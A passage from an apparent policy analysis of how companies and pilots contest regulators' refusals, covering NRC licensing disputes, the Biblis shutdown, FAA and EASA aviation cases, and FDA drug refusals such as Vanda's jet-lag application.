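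Engineers at Sargent & Lundy then judged that none of the faults found during the reinspections mattered for safety. The firm had designed the plant, so it had a stake in the finding. Edison's opponents doubted that a programme for testing inspectors could show much about the quality of the construction. The licensing board accepted that the programme had limited value for this purpose, but it was impressed that so many reinspections had found nothing significant. It authorized the licences on 16 October 1984, and the appeal board upheld that decision in December.

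Edison won authorization for its licences nine months after the refusal, without going to court. The reinspections were nearly finished when the board refused the licences, so the refusal didn't cause them. But it forced Edison to defend the results in front of its opponents, when Edison had wanted the NRC's staff to check them privately after the hearings. The board's members had little to fear from an appeal, because they were judges and others had to defend their decision.

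### Honeywell

Honeywell's dispute was about money for cleaning up its plant in Metropolis, Illinois, which converts uranium ore concentrate into a gas used to make reactor fuel. NRC rules require the owner of such a plant to show that it can pay for the cleanup when the plant closes. A company with a good credit rating may simply promise to pay if its tangible net worth, which leaves out assets such as reputation, is at least ten times the expected cost. The expected cost for Metropolis was about $156 million.

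By 2006 Honeywell no longer met this test. Because it had grown by buying other companies, much of its value was goodwill, an intangible asset that includes the premium a buyer pays over the book value of what it acquires. Honeywell asked the NRC for an exemption that would let it count goodwill. The staff granted one in 2007 and another in 2008, each for about a year, because the company had an "A" credit rating and easily passed the test with goodwill included.

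In December 2009 the nuclear regulator refused a third request from Honeywell. Honeywell's tangible net worth had fallen from $70 million at the end of 2006 to minus $1.45 billion a year later and minus $5.27 billion at the end of 2008. The company went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

The NRC argued that the case was moot because the year in question had ended. The judges disagreed, because Honeywell might well request an exemption again. On the merits, Rogers (2010), in *Honeywell International, Inc. v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found that the staff had not explained why they changed their minds. Honeywell's tangible net worth had been falling when they granted both earlier exemptions and was already negative when they granted the second. The staff had also asked the company for more financial information, including data on how often highly rated companies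 default, and then failed to address it.

The court vacated the refusal and remanded the request, but it did not suggest that Honeywell deserved the exemption. Rogers wrote that the NRC might reasonably have decided that goodwill could not make up for such a decline. She also listed questions the staff had left open, such as how far tangible net worth had to fall before goodwill was no longer enough. An agency that wanted to refuse again could learn from her opinion most of what it would need to explain.

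The staff refused again on 25 April 2011. In the NRC's *Response to Court Remand on Denial of Exemption Request* (2011), they used only the information available in December 2009 but gave much fuller reasons. They had granted the first two exemptions because they believed the shortfall was temporary, but a third year of decline suggested otherwise. The financial crisis had shown that credit ratings were less reliable than the staff had thought. Ratings also took goodwill into account, so a company that relied on both was relying too heavily on the same asset. The staff admitted that the 2008 exemption had been "a closer call".

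The *Chenery* rule would have stopped the NRC's lawyers from offering these new reasons in court, but the staff could rely on them in a new decision.

Honeywell then demanded a hearing. It was entitled to one only because it had requested the exemption as part of a change to its licence, and not on its own. The licensing board heard two witnesses for Honeywell and five for the staff. In February 2012 it too decided against the company, finding that the exemption could put the cleanup money at risk. Honeywell complained to the commissioners that the board had refused to consider anything that happened after 2009. Early in 2013, in CLI-13-01, the commissioners upheld the board on that point and on the facts.

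No further court challenge led to a reported decision. By then the NRC had changed the general rule to let companies count goodwill if they had at least $21 million in tangible net worth. Honeywell had been billions of dollars short of that at the end of 2008.

The dispute lasted almost four years and concerned an exemption that would have expired in May 2010. In the meantime, Honeywell had to buy a surety bond, a guarantee from an outside firm. It had estimated that a letter of credit, a comparable guarantee, would cost between $1.5 million and $2 million a year. Losing in court did not deter the NRC's staff from refusing again. But very little was at stake for either side, and a refusal that keeps a finished reactor idle would put the staff under far more pressure.

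### Texas, Utah and Last Energy

Texas, Utah and Last Energy, a company that develops very small reactors, took a more radical approach. In the State of Texas' *Complaint for Declaratory Relief and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2024), filed on 30 December in a federal trial court in Tyler, Texas, they argued that the NRC had no power to require licences for some small reactors. The NRC had not refused any of them a licence.

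The Atomic Energy Act requires a licence for a "utilization facility", which it defines as equipment that uses enough nuclear material to matter for national defence, or uses it in a way that affects public health and safety. Since 1956 the agency's rule has covered practically every reactor. The plaintiffs, including Texas, Utah and the reactor developer Last Energy, argued that the NRC had exceeded its authority by applying this rule to small, low-power designs, according to King & Spalding's *Texas, Utah and Small Modular Reactor (“SMR”) Developer Launch Lawsuit*. A spokesperson for Last Energy said the case would decide when a reactor is "so safe that it is below concern for federal licensing" (Nuclear News, *Last Energy, Texas, Utah allege NRC overstepping in SMR regulation*, 2025).

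A challenge like this largely avoids the deference that protected the NRC in Honeywell's case, because after *Loper Bright* judges decide for themselves what "utilization facility" means. If the plaintiffs had won, the NRC could not have refused such reactors, however good its technical reasons.

The NRC responded that Texas had sued decades too late. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, the agency argued that such claims expire after six years and that Texas had been operating reactors under the 1956 definition since at least 1957. The NRC also argued that the plaintiffs had sued in the wrong district. The time limit was a good argument against Texas but a weaker one against a young company, because the Supreme Court had held in *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024) that the six years start only when a rule first injures the person who sues.

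In April 2025, the State of Texas' *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory Relief and Vacatur* (2025) added Florida, Louisiana, Arizona's legislature and two more reactor companies, Deep Fission and Valar Atomics, as plaintiffs. The judge put the case on hold soon afterwards (Bloomberg Law's *Red States’ Suit Over Nuclear Reactor License Costs Put on Hold* (2025)). At the end of June he extended the pause, after both sides told him they had found possible ways to settle (ExchangeMonitor's *Lawsuit challenging NRC’s SMR licensing paused until September* (2025)).

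Politics probably helped. President Trump ordered an overhaul of the NRC in May 2025. That month Adam Blake, an official from his Department of Government Efficiency, joined the agency on secondment. Blake believed part of his job was to help settle the suit, according to an anonymous source in E&E News' *NRC lawsuit could hand states power over advanced reactors*.

The parties settled on 1 December 2026. The terms appear in secwatch.observer's *Deep Fission, Last Energy, Valar settle NRC lawsuit* (2026), a summary of Deep Fission's report to investors. The settlement ends the case with prejudice, so the companies cannot bring the same claims again, but they may still challenge the NRC's future actions, including a reactor rule it is now preparing. The NRC admitted no fault. It sent Deep Fission a letter promising to work in good faith on a way to license its reactor, but no court can enforce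 the promise, and the letter does not guarantee a licence or a date.

Two years of litigation formally won the companies only a letter. They had meanwhile gained more from the Department of Energy, whose pilot programme includes both Deep Fission and Last Energy. In October 2026 the department approved the safety analysis for Last Energy's pilot reactor in Texas, leaving one more review before it could start up (World Nuclear News' *Last Energy's Texas micro-modular reactor clears safety analysis* (2026)). The administration wanted faster licensing anyway, so it is hard to say whether the lawsuit had any effect of its own. No judge ruled on how far the NRC's power extends, and another company could raise the question again.

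### Biblis

The NRC did not risk having to pay for a company's losses in any of these American cases. German authorities did face that risk after they shut down the Biblis nuclear plant in 2011. The shutdown was an adverse decision rather than a refusal, because RWE, the plant's owner, already had permission to run both reactors.

Four days after the Fukushima accident began in March 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel announced that Germany's oldest reactors would close for three months while experts reviewed their safety. Germany's states supervise its nuclear plants, so the federal environment ministry asked them to issue the orders. Hesse ordered RWE to stop running Biblis A and not to restart Biblis B, which was down for maintenance. RWE complied but sued on 1 April.

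Hesse's higher administrative court ruled in February 2013 that the order was unlawful. The state had not given RWE a chance to comment before issuing it. The state also had not met the conditions of the law it relied on, which allows a temporary shutdown when a plant breaches its licence or poses a danger. Fukushima was a reason to check every plant, but Hesse had not identified anything wrong at Biblis. The state had the burden of proof in this case, whereas the NRC could turn down Oklo without showing that its reactor was dangerous. The Federal Administrative Court rejected Hesse's attempt to appeal that December.

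RWE then claimed about €235 million in damages from Hesse and the federal government. Under German law, a company can lose such a claim if it failed to challenge the unlawful act when it could. In 2016 courts rejected similar claims by the utilities EnBW and E.ON, which had obeyed their shutdown orders without suing. RWE had sued in time, so it had a better case. But it appears to have dropped its claim late in 2016, when the utilities and the government were settling who would pay for nuclear waste, and to have received nothing for the three-month shutdown.

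RWE did receive money over a different decision. In the summer of 2011, parliament passed a law that closed Biblis for good and set end dates for Germany's remaining reactors. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the law in 2016 but required compensation for some wasted investments and for electricity the companies had been entitled to generate and no longer could. In 2021, the government agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion, including €880 million to RWE.

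## How have airlines, aircraft makers and pilots fought aviation refusals?

American pilots contest Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decisions hundreds of times a year. Airlines sue occasionally, and large aircraft makers hardly ever do, although a refusal or a grounding can cost the makers billions of dollars.

### Two routes

A pilot who is refused a certificate, or anyone whose certificate the FAA suspends or revokes, can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that also investigates crashes. One of its judges holds a hearing and can affirm, reverse or modify the FAA's action, according to ACUS, a federal body that studies how agencies work. The loser can appeal to the Board's five members, and then to court. The FAA has to prove its case when it suspends or revokes a certificate, but a refused applicant has to show that he qualifies.

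Challenges to other FAA orders go directly to a federal court of appeals rather than to the NTSB. A company denied a type certificate, which approves an aircraft's design, has 60 days to petition the court. As in nuclear cases, the court hears no witnesses, so the maker of an airliner can't get the fresh hearing on the evidence that is available to a private pilot with a heart condition.

Pilots use their route heavily. In the year to September 2025 the Board's judges received 271 new cases, including 130 about refused medical certificates, which pilots need to fly, according to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The judges held only 20 hearings, so most disputes end without one. Some that do reach a hearing take many years. In April 2025 the NTSB (2025) ruled on an FAA appeal against a decision that an NTSB judge had announced in February 2017.

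Pilots who lose before the Board sometimes win in court, usually because the Board's reasoning was flawed. Michael Manin, an airline pilot, had given incorrect information about his criminal history on medical forms. In *Manin v. NTSB* (FindLaw), the court of appeals in Washington, D.C., vacated the Board's decision against him because it departed from the Board's own precedents without explanation. Like Honeywell, Manin won only a new decision from the agency.

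### Orders that take effect at once

A pilot who appeals an ordinary revocation can usually keep flying until the case is over. But the FAA can issue an emergency order if it decides that safety requires one, and that order takes effect immediately and stays in force during the appeal.

In exchange, the pilot gets a fast hearing. According to the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*, the pilot has two days to dispute that there is an emergency, and the NTSB rules on that within five days. The pilot has ten days to appeal against the order, and a judge must complete the hearing within 30 days. If either side then goes to the full Board, the Board must decide within 60 days of the original appeal. Many pilots waive the fast timetable because they would rather have time to prepare. They did so in 39 cases in the year to September 2025, when the NTSB received 90 emergency appeals.

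The FAA came to rely on emergency orders partly because ordinary appeals were so slow. In 1990 it decided that when someone was not qualified to hold a certificate, it should generally revoke the certificate at once instead of waiting for an appeal to finish. According to *FAA's Use of Emergency Orders to Revoke or Suspend Operating Certificates* (1998), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, emergency revocations rose from 184 in 1990 to between 264 and 382 a year afterwards. In these cases, the prospect of long appeals led the FAA to use a stronger order rather than become more lenient.

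A time limit may have had a similar effect. Pilots can ask the NTSB to dismiss a complaint about conduct more than six months old, but the D.C. Circuit has explained that this rule does not apply if the FAA alleges that the pilot is unqualified. In *Acting unethically?*, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) accuses the FAA of letting investigations drag on and then alleging a lack of qualification to escape the limit. AOPA represents pilots and so has an interest in making this accusation, but the auditors did find that in half of all emergency cases the FAA took more than about four months to issue the order, and sometimes more than two years.

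The best figures on outcomes cover cases that the FAA opened with an emergency order and closed between 1990 and 1997. Of those 3,742 cases, 52 (1.4%) ended in a reversal, and the FAA dropped another 170. The auditors' count includes people who never appealed, so it understates the chance of a reversal for those who did. FAA officials told the auditors that the agency was reluctant to issue emergency orders without clear and convincing evidence. This explanation flatters the agency, but it is consistent with the low reversal rate.

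Pilots do better in appeals from the judges to the full Board. AVweb's *Reviewing NTSB Appeals in 2002*, a lawyer's review of a year of the Board's decisions, found that certificate holders won 15 of their 61 appeals. The FAA won four of its 16 and dropped six.

Companies rarely face emergency revocations, and the ones that do are small. Between January 1987 and May 1991 the FAA issued 52 to air taxis and commuter airlines and none to a major airline, according to GAO's *Emergency Revocation Orders of Air Carrier Certificates* (1991). The NTSB overturned two for lack of evidence, and the FAA reduced three to lesser penalties. Air taxis had 15 times the accident rate of major airlines, which may explain why no major airline received one, but the FAA may also have been warier of companies that could afford a long fight.

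### Bob Hoover's medical certificate

Bob Hoover, a famous American airshow pilot, was 70 when two FAA inspectors watched him perform in Oklahoma City in 1992. Two months later they reported that he had flown badly and looked frail. Hoover took medical tests at the FAA's request, and according to AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”*, the doctors who examined him in December 1992, including a psychiatrist the FAA had appointed, found him fit. The FAA still grounded him in April 1993 and revoked his medical certificate that December. AOPA Pilot's *Justice for Hoover* notes that he had flown another 33 shows before the agency acted, which cast doubt on whether there was an emergency.

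The two sides disagreed over whether to compare Hoover's scores on tests of mental function with those of all adults, other pilots, or people of his own age and schooling. An NTSB judge ruled for Hoover, but the Board reversed that decision in February 1994. In November the court of appeals upheld the Board in a few sentences, finding substantial evidence for the revocation (D.C. Circuit's *Robert A. Hoover, Petitioner, v. National Transportation Safety Board* (1994)).

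A year later the FAA gave Hoover a restricted certificate. In AVweb's *The FAA's Anthony J. Broderick Talks About the Bob Hoover Affair* (1995), Broderick, a senior FAA official, denied that the agency had given in to public anger and said new medical data had changed its doctors' minds. He also said the FAA had worked informally with Hoover for nearly a year until Hoover began legal proceedings, and that it made little sense to negotiate with someone while fighting him in court. Talks resumed around the time of the appeal ruling. Broderick insisted that the FAA would have considered new data at any point and that Hoover had offered none outside the courtroom. Even so, the lawsuit seems to have delayed the talks that eventually got Hoover flying again.

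Hoover advised other pilots never to answer an FAA request for tests without a lawyer, because the tests he agreed to take had given the agency its evidence against him. If many pilots follow that advice, the FAA will know less about their health.

His case did change the law. Senator James Inhofe of Oklahoma, himself a pilot, sponsored the Hoover Bill with support from airlines and pilots' unions. Since April 2000, the resulting law has let certificate holders ask the NTSB to review the FAA's claim that there is an emergency. If the NTSB rejects the claim, the pilot can fly while the main case goes on.

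None of the first 24 pilots and other staff who petitioned under this right won a stay. The Board had told its judges to assume that all the FAA's allegations were true. One of the 24 was an airline dispatcher named Baird. When the FAA questioned her training records, she sent further proof and heard nothing for five months. Then the FAA suspended her certificate as an emergency. The NTSB's chief judge called this "quite dismaying" but ruled against her. In 2012 the Board kept the assumption but let its judges also consider the pilot's evidence, according to AOPA's *Final rule hones NTSB role in enforcement appeals*. The Board received only 14 such petitions in the year to September 2025.

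Inhofe went further after his own dispute with the FAA, which had made him take remedial training for landing on a closed runway. His Pilot's Bill of Rights became law in August 2012. The FAA must now generally tell pilots when it is investigating them and give them the evidence. NTSB judges must follow the federal courts' rules of evidence where practicable. The act also repealed a provision that had bound the NTSB to the FAA's interpretation of its own rules. A pilot who loses before the NTSB can now go to a federal trial court instead of a court of appeals.

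Pilots have also used the act as a defence. The act required a study of the FAA's medical application form and a response from the agency. The law firm Amundsen Davis reports that the FAA never responded on one disputed question, and that a judge gave a pilot some latitude to build a defence around the lack of a response.

Hoover lost in court, but he was famous and had a senator's support, and the rules changed for everyone. Most people who lose to a regulator cannot expect the rules to change, though a large company might.

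### Foreign airlines and the DC-10

On 25 May 1979 an engine tore off an American Airlines DC-10 as it took off from Chicago. The plane crashed, killing all 271 people on board. The FAA ordered inspections, found cracks in other aircraft and grounded American DC-10s until their owners had checked them more thoroughly.

A passengers' association thought this was too little and sued to make the FAA ground every DC-10 until the problem was solved. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* reports that one federal judge deferred to the agency, but another, Aubrey Robinson, ordered the grounding.

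The FAA suspended the DC-10's type certificate early on 6 June, after finding cracks that the first inspections had missed. Later that day it barred foreign DC-10s from American airspace. European authorities drew up their own inspection programme and cleared their aircraft to fly again from 19 June, but the FAA would not let them in. British Caledonian sued on 27 June, and Lufthansa, Swissair and a third airline followed in July. The FAA lifted the suspension and the ban on 13 July.

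The airlines continued the case and won in 1981. The FAA argued that it was moot, but Robb (1981), in *British Caledonian Airways Limited, Petitioner, v. Langhorne Bond*, held that the same thing could happen again and would again end before a court could rule. The D.C. Circuit has been less willing to hear such complaints when the NTSB has already given the certificate holder a full hearing.

On the merits, Robb relied on the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. It requires countries to recognize each other's airworthiness certificates unless the country that issued them falls below international minimum standards. The FAA had never accused the European authorities of that. Robb wrote that the FAA "must grasp that nettle" and make the accusation if it wanted to rely on it, even if doing so was diplomatically awkward. The court set aside the ban.

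This was a victory on a point of law. Robb stressed that he did not need to examine any technical material, and he did not find that the DC-10 had been safe in June 1979. The ruling also came more than two years too late to return any aircraft to service. The airlines hoped to claim damages, but the court expressed no opinion on whether they could.

### Technical judgment in European courts

Challenges to an aviation regulator's technical judgment have fared worse. Heli-Flight, a German helicopter company, wanted to fly a Robinson R66, a small American turbine helicopter. The FAA had certified the model in 2010, but the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had not, partly because of doubts about the R66's hydraulic controls. Heli-Flight therefore asked EASA to approve "flight conditions", a set of restrictions under which an aircraft can fly without a normal certificate. EASA refused in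 January 2012, and its internal appeal board upheld the refusal.

Heli-Flight asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, arguing that EASA had misjudged whether the helicopter could fly safely under the conditions the company proposed. The judges treated EASA's judgment as a complex technical assessment and looked only for a manifest error. They found none and ruled for EASA in December 2014.

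Heli-Flight then appealed to the Court of Justice and lost again. According to the headnotes in the European Court of Justice's *Heli-Flight/AESA* (2016), the issues included the judge's role in technical cases and whether the General Court had been obliged to seek more information.

By then the dispute had little practical importance. The dealer Heli Air announced that on 29 May 2014 the British authorities had approved the first R66 with European certification, more than six months before the General Court ruled. Robinson, the manufacturer, got the certificate by staying in EASA's certification process despite heavy fees, while a company that sued over the same helicopter won nothing. The trade site HeliHub (2014) reported that January that the fees could total €1,050,000, plus €25,000 for each further month.

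Judges defer in the same way when a regulator has been lenient. The operators of Oxford, Biggin Hill and Farnborough airports compete for private jets with RAF Northolt, a military airfield in London that also takes civil flights. In January 2024 they complained to Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) about obstacles around Northolt and the information available to pilots. The CAA visited the airfield and made 23 observations with recommended corrections. But it decided not to restrict civil flights, and the rival operators sued.

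Northolt's rivals lost on every ground in *Oxford Aviation Services v Civil Aviation Authority* (2026). They argued that a rational regulator would have compared Northolt, item by item, with the standards for licensed civil airports. The High Court found that the law required no such comparison, according to CMS's *High Court upholds CAA's safety assessment of civil aviation operations*. The CAA had asked whether the airfield was safe for civil flights and had answered reasonably. The rivals also argued that the CAA had misread international guidance on obstacles. The judge did not decide what the guidance meant, only whether the CAA's reading was tenable.

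The court relied on *Mott*, a salmon-fishing case in which the regulator had been strict. If the CAA had closed Northolt to civil jets after an equally careful review, it could have expected the same deference.

### Why aircraft makers seldom sue

Reported cases of a large manufacturer suing over a refused type certificate are hard to find, partly because refusals are rare. Certifying an airliner takes years, and the maker and the regulator settle disagreements along the way, much as reactor companies do with the NRC. A maker that expects a refusal can also withdraw its request. In January 2024 Boeing dropped its request to exempt the 737 MAX 7 from a safety standard that its engine anti-icing system did not meet.

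But this does not explain why makers also accept groundings. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, and kept it grounded for 20 months. This cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, but Boeing did not sue. It had publicly supported the grounding on the day the FAA announced it.

Reputation is an obvious explanation, since suing to return the MAX to service would have reminded passengers why it was grounded. But manufacturers don't always keep quiet to protect their image. In 1979, Time reported that McDonnell Douglas, which made the DC-10, had called the FAA's order "extreme and unwarranted".

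A maker's dependence on the regulator probably matters more. Boeing needed the FAA to approve its repairs to the MAX, and it needs the agency's approval for every new model and significant design change. If the FAA treats litigants as Broderick described, a lawsuit could have slowed all of these approvals. The foreign airlines in the DC-10 case had less to fear, because their own governments certified their aircraft. Pilots depend on the FAA too, but a pilot who has already lost his certificate has little more to lose by suing.

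A lawsuit would also have been a poor way to end the grounding. Judges would have deferred to the FAA on whether the repairs worked, and a ruling could easily have taken longer than the 20 months the grounding lasted. Even a quick victory would not have helped with the regulators in China and Europe, which had grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

Some people suggest that manufacturers rarely sue because of delegation. The FAA lets approved employees of a manufacturer do much of the certification work on its behalf, so fewer disputes reach the agency. That may well reduce refusals, but it cannot be the only reason for the lack of lawsuits, because Boeing did not sue even after the FAA took back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft in November 2019.

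Large manufacturers can also get what they want without suing. In December 2022 Congress exempted two MAX models from a deadline for new cockpit-alert standards, after Boeing lobbied for relief. A House committee that investigated the MAX found in 2020 that FAA managers had several times overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. In one case, FAA specialists objected that debris from a failed engine could cut the plane's rudder cables. Their managers accepted Boeing's design, so there was no refusal for Boeing to challenge in court.

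## How have drug companies fought refusals?

Drug companies depend on the FDA much as Boeing depends on the FAA, and they seldom sue over a refusal either. They usually run another trial or give up on the drug. The main exception is Vanda Pharmaceuticals, a small company that has spent more than seven years fighting for permission to sell a pill for jet lag. In 2025 it won a ruling that makes it harder for the FDA to refuse a drug without a hearing.

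### From the letter to the court

The FDA usually turns a drug down by sending a complete response letter. Nostrum Pharmaceuticals, which makes a generic version of the asthma drug theophylline, tried to challenge one of these letters directly in court. The effective dose of theophylline is close to the toxic one, so in 2020 the FDA asked for a stricter study of how consistently patients absorb Nostrum's tablets. Nostrum thought its simpler studies were enough. Millett (2022), in *Nostrum Pharmaceuticals, LLC v. United States Food and Drug Administration*, dismissed the case without considering who was right. Courts may review only an order refusing an application, and the letter was not one because Nostrum could still have persuaded the agency to approve its tablets.

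A company must take several more steps to get such an order. An optional first step is to raise the dispute with more senior officials in the FDA's drug centre. The company then asks for the opportunity for a hearing. The FDA then has 60 days to either approve the drug or issue a notice that proposes to refuse it and invites the company to request a hearing.

The company then sends in its evidence, and the FDA decides whether to hold a hearing. If it finds no "genuine and substantial" dispute about the facts, it can refuse the drug without one, a step it calls summary judgment. Otherwise it holds the hearing. The company can go to a federal court of appeals only after the commissioner or a deputy signs an order refusing approval.

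The FDA has 180 days by statute to approve an application or offer a hearing. But under the agency's rules, a company that receives a complete response letter "agrees" to extend that deadline until it resubmits, withdraws or asks for a hearing. Vanda Pharmaceuticals' *Complaint* (2024), filed over an application to market a drug for insomnia, alleges that the FDA uses this system to avoid ever issuing a refusal that a court can review. A federal trial judge had already found in January 2024 that the FDA's rules conflicted with the statute's tighter timetable.

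Vanda has a point, but a quick formal refusal would be worse for the many companies that can fix their applications.

### Why most companies run another trial

Companies whose drugs are refused often win approval by applying again. In *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval of Initial Applications for New Drugs* (2014), Leonard Sacks and colleagues at the FDA looked at 302 applications for new kinds of drug between 2000 and 2012. The agency turned down 151 of them at first but later approved 71 of those, with a median delay of 435 days. Companies with fixable problems are the most likely to try again, so these figures don't show how every refused drug would fare if resubmitted. Still, few lawsuits finish in 435 days, and a company that wins one may get only a new decision from the FDA, rather than approval.

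Vanda itself once got a refused drug approved without suing. In July 2008 the FDA turned down its schizophrenia drug Fanapt and asked for another trial. Vanda met with the agency, sent a fuller answer to its objections and won approval the following May. Fanapt is now Vanda's best-selling product.

Companies also have reason to avoid court because a lawsuit makes the FDA's criticisms public. In a 2015 *BMJ* study, Peter Lurie and colleagues compared 61 complete response letters with the companies' press releases. Companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and 13 of the releases they did issue mentioned none of the FDA's specific objections. This reason has weakened since 2025, when the FDA began publishing many of the letters.

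The political scientist Daniel Carpenter gives a broader explanation in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA. He argues that the agency's power comes from its reputation as well as its statute. Doctors, scientists and members of Congress have generally trusted it to protect patients, so a company that attacks it has few allies. The company will also need the FDA to approve its next drug.

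Much of that reputation dates from thalidomide. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, began reviewing the sedative. She kept finding the application incomplete and asking for more data, while the manufacturer pressed her to approve it. Late in 1961 doctors in Europe linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application a few months later. Kelsey never had to issue a final refusal. If the manufacturer had been able to force one after 180 days, she would have had to defend it before anyone knew about the birth defects. That would have been much harder, though she might well have succeeded, because the company had to prove the drug safe.

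Carpenter's account is hard to separate from a simpler one, which is that a regulator with a veto over every new product would intimidate companies even if nobody admired it. But his argument does help to explain why judges and politicians have so rarely sided with the companies.

Very few refusals reach a court. In the decade to 2025, the D.C. Circuit appears to have ruled on the merits of only two refusals to approve a new drug or a new use for an existing one. One was Vanda's. In the other, decided in 2020, the court upheld the refusal of an opioid painkiller that the manufacturer wanted to label as hard to abuse. E-cigarette makers, whose applications the FDA refused in bulk, have sued far more often.

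### The jet-lag application

Vanda's drug tasimelteon, sold as Hetlioz, treats a rare disorder in which the body clock drifts out of step with day and night. Most of the patients are blind. In 2018 Vanda applied to sell the drug for jet lag as well.

The company relied mainly on three trials, which *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (Garcia, 2025) describes in detail. The main measure in each was either how quickly people fell properly asleep or how well they slept during the first two-thirds of the night, based on recordings of their brain activity. People who took tasimelteon did significantly better in all three trials. Two of the trials took place in a laboratory, and no one in them crossed a time zone.

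Participants also rated how sleepy or alert they felt, using the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale and a visual scale. These ratings were secondary measures, but much of the later dispute was about them.

The FDA turned the application down in 2019. It considered that jet lag impairs how travellers function the next day as well as how they sleep, and it did not accept that the alertness ratings measured this. Vanda met the agency repeatedly and went through formal dispute resolution twice, losing both times. In June 2022 it asked the FDA for a notice of opportunity for a hearing. The FDA issued the notice two months later, and Vanda requested the hearing in November. It eventually submitted five expert declarations.

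Vanda also sued over the delay. In January 2024 a trial judge ruled that the FDA must either resolve the application, which had been pending for "almost 2,000 days", or start a hearing (Fierce Pharma's *Vanda touts 'landmark' win over FDA in yearslong dispute*). On 29 February the FDA refused the drug without a hearing. Vanda's first victory thus mainly sped up the refusal, but the company could now go to the court of appeals.

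### "Conclusively deficient"

If the FDA refuses a drug without a hearing, it has to show that a hearing would have been pointless. Judges are particularly deferential when the FDA relies on a precise standard that the application failed to meet, but when it relies only on a general one, it must show that the company's evidence is "conclusively deficient". The drug statute requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, meaning adequate and well-controlled trials. Garcia treated this as a general standard, so the FDA had to meet the harder test.

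The FDA mainly argued that Vanda had no evidence about how people functioned the next day and had merely assumed that those who felt more alert would function better. Garcia agreed that this would have justified the refusal if true. But one of Vanda's experts, Daniel Combs, had cited research that linked scores on the Karolinska scale to mental performance. Another, Thomas Roth, had listed five studies of jet lag that used the scale. The FDA had called the experts' views unsupported, although they had given reasons and references.

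The agency had also criticized some of the studies themselves. It dismissed two because the volunteers were Swedish or Chinese rather than American. It claimed, without offering evidence, that people in Vanda's trials might not realize that "rather alert" means less alert than "alert". Garcia thought objections like these were minor or implausible, and at most showed a scientific disagreement that should be settled at a hearing.

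The FDA's best objection was that Vanda had not specified in advance how it would analyse some of the secondary results. A company that chooses its analysis after seeing the data can try several until one gives a favourable answer by chance. Garcia accepted that such a flaw might be conclusive if the FDA explained it fully and the company had no good reply. But an expert named Platt had pooled the three trials and argued that the risk of a false positive was negligible. The FDA responded to this analysis only in a footnote to its decision, which cited a submission from its drug centre. Garcia wrote that the court's job was "not to choose among expert opinions", and sent the case back.

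The court did not find that tasimelteon works for jet lag, or that the FDA would need conclusive proof against the drug to reject it after a hearing. At that stage, Vanda would again have to show that the drug works, and judges would defer to the FDA's judgment between competing experts.

If the FDA had issued a regulation requiring every jet-lag trial to include a specific test of daytime performance, such as a session in a driving simulator, Vanda's application would not have met the requirement, whatever its experts thought of sleepiness scales. The FDA could then probably have refused the application without a hearing. Companies could have challenged the regulation itself, but the FDA would not have had to defend the same scientific choice in every case.

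This conflicts with the change-of-position doctrine, which gives agencies a reason to keep their guidance vague. A regulator may do best to put settled requirements in precise regulations and make its guidance on the rest more tentative. A new regulator of frontier AI would have few settled requirements because the tests change quickly, so it would probably have to base its first refusals on a general standard.

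### What the FDA won

Vanda had argued that the FDA must hold a hearing whenever a refused company asks for one, because the statute says a hearing "shall commence" within a fixed period. Garcia read those words as setting a deadline only for hearings that are held. He followed a 1973 Supreme Court decision that let the FDA withdraw drugs from the market without a hearing when the manufacturer had no real case. Otherwise the agency would have to spend time on hearings for hopeless applications.

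The court also upheld the FDA's definition of jet lag. The agency took it from the standard international classification of sleep disorders, which describes impaired daytime function as an essential feature of jet lag. Vanda objected that the FDA had not required makers of other sleep drugs to prove an effect on similar symptoms, but the classification did not describe those symptoms as essential to the other disorders. Vanda must therefore still prove that its drug helps people function the next day, the part of its case that the FDA doubts most.

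As a fallback, Vanda proposed selling tasimelteon only for the insomnia that comes with jet lag. The FDA often considers narrower uses, but it refused to consider this one because Vanda had proposed it after the complete response letter. Vanda replied that FDA officials had discouraged the idea when the company raised it informally. Garcia was not persuaded, because Vanda had still chosen not to apply for the narrower use in time.

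Finally, Vanda argued that the deputy commissioner who signed the refusal lacked the constitutional authority to do so. Vanda had not raised this argument with the agency first, and the court declined to consider it.

### After the ruling

Vanda called the decision a "sweeping win" that "significantly alters the relationship between the FDA and the parties it regulates", according to Fierce Pharma. The company also quoted the court's remark that each trial had shown a significant improvement on its main measure. The quotation is accurate, but those measures covered only sleep, not effects the next day.

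Outside lawyers also expected large effects. Arnold & Porter's *The Demise of FDA's Administrative Summary Judgment Standard* (2025) warned of a possible "avalanche" of challenges from companies that the FDA had denied a hearing, and suggested that companies might use experts to manufacture factual disputes. That risk is real because a company can nearly always find an expert who disagrees with the FDA. But the court required specific reasons and supporting studies, which are harder to produce for a bad drug.

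In the autumn of 2025 the FDA agreed to review the jet-lag application again by 7 January 2026, and in return Vanda agreed to drop two lawsuits and pause a third (Fierce Pharma's *Vanda and the FDA make nice, agreeing to squash several disputes*). The court had just said that the FDA could refuse another review. According to Pharmaceutical Executive (2025), the FDA would also consider narrower uses that focused on sleep.

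The new review did not end in approval. On 2 March 2026 the FDA granted Vanda a formal hearing on its proposal to refuse the drug (American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Grants Hearing to Review Expanded Jet Lag Treatment Refusal*). Vanda's chief executive called it the first such hearing on a drug approval in more than 40 years. Elsewhere in its announcement, the company said more cautiously that public records indicated a gap of decades, "potentially over 40 years".

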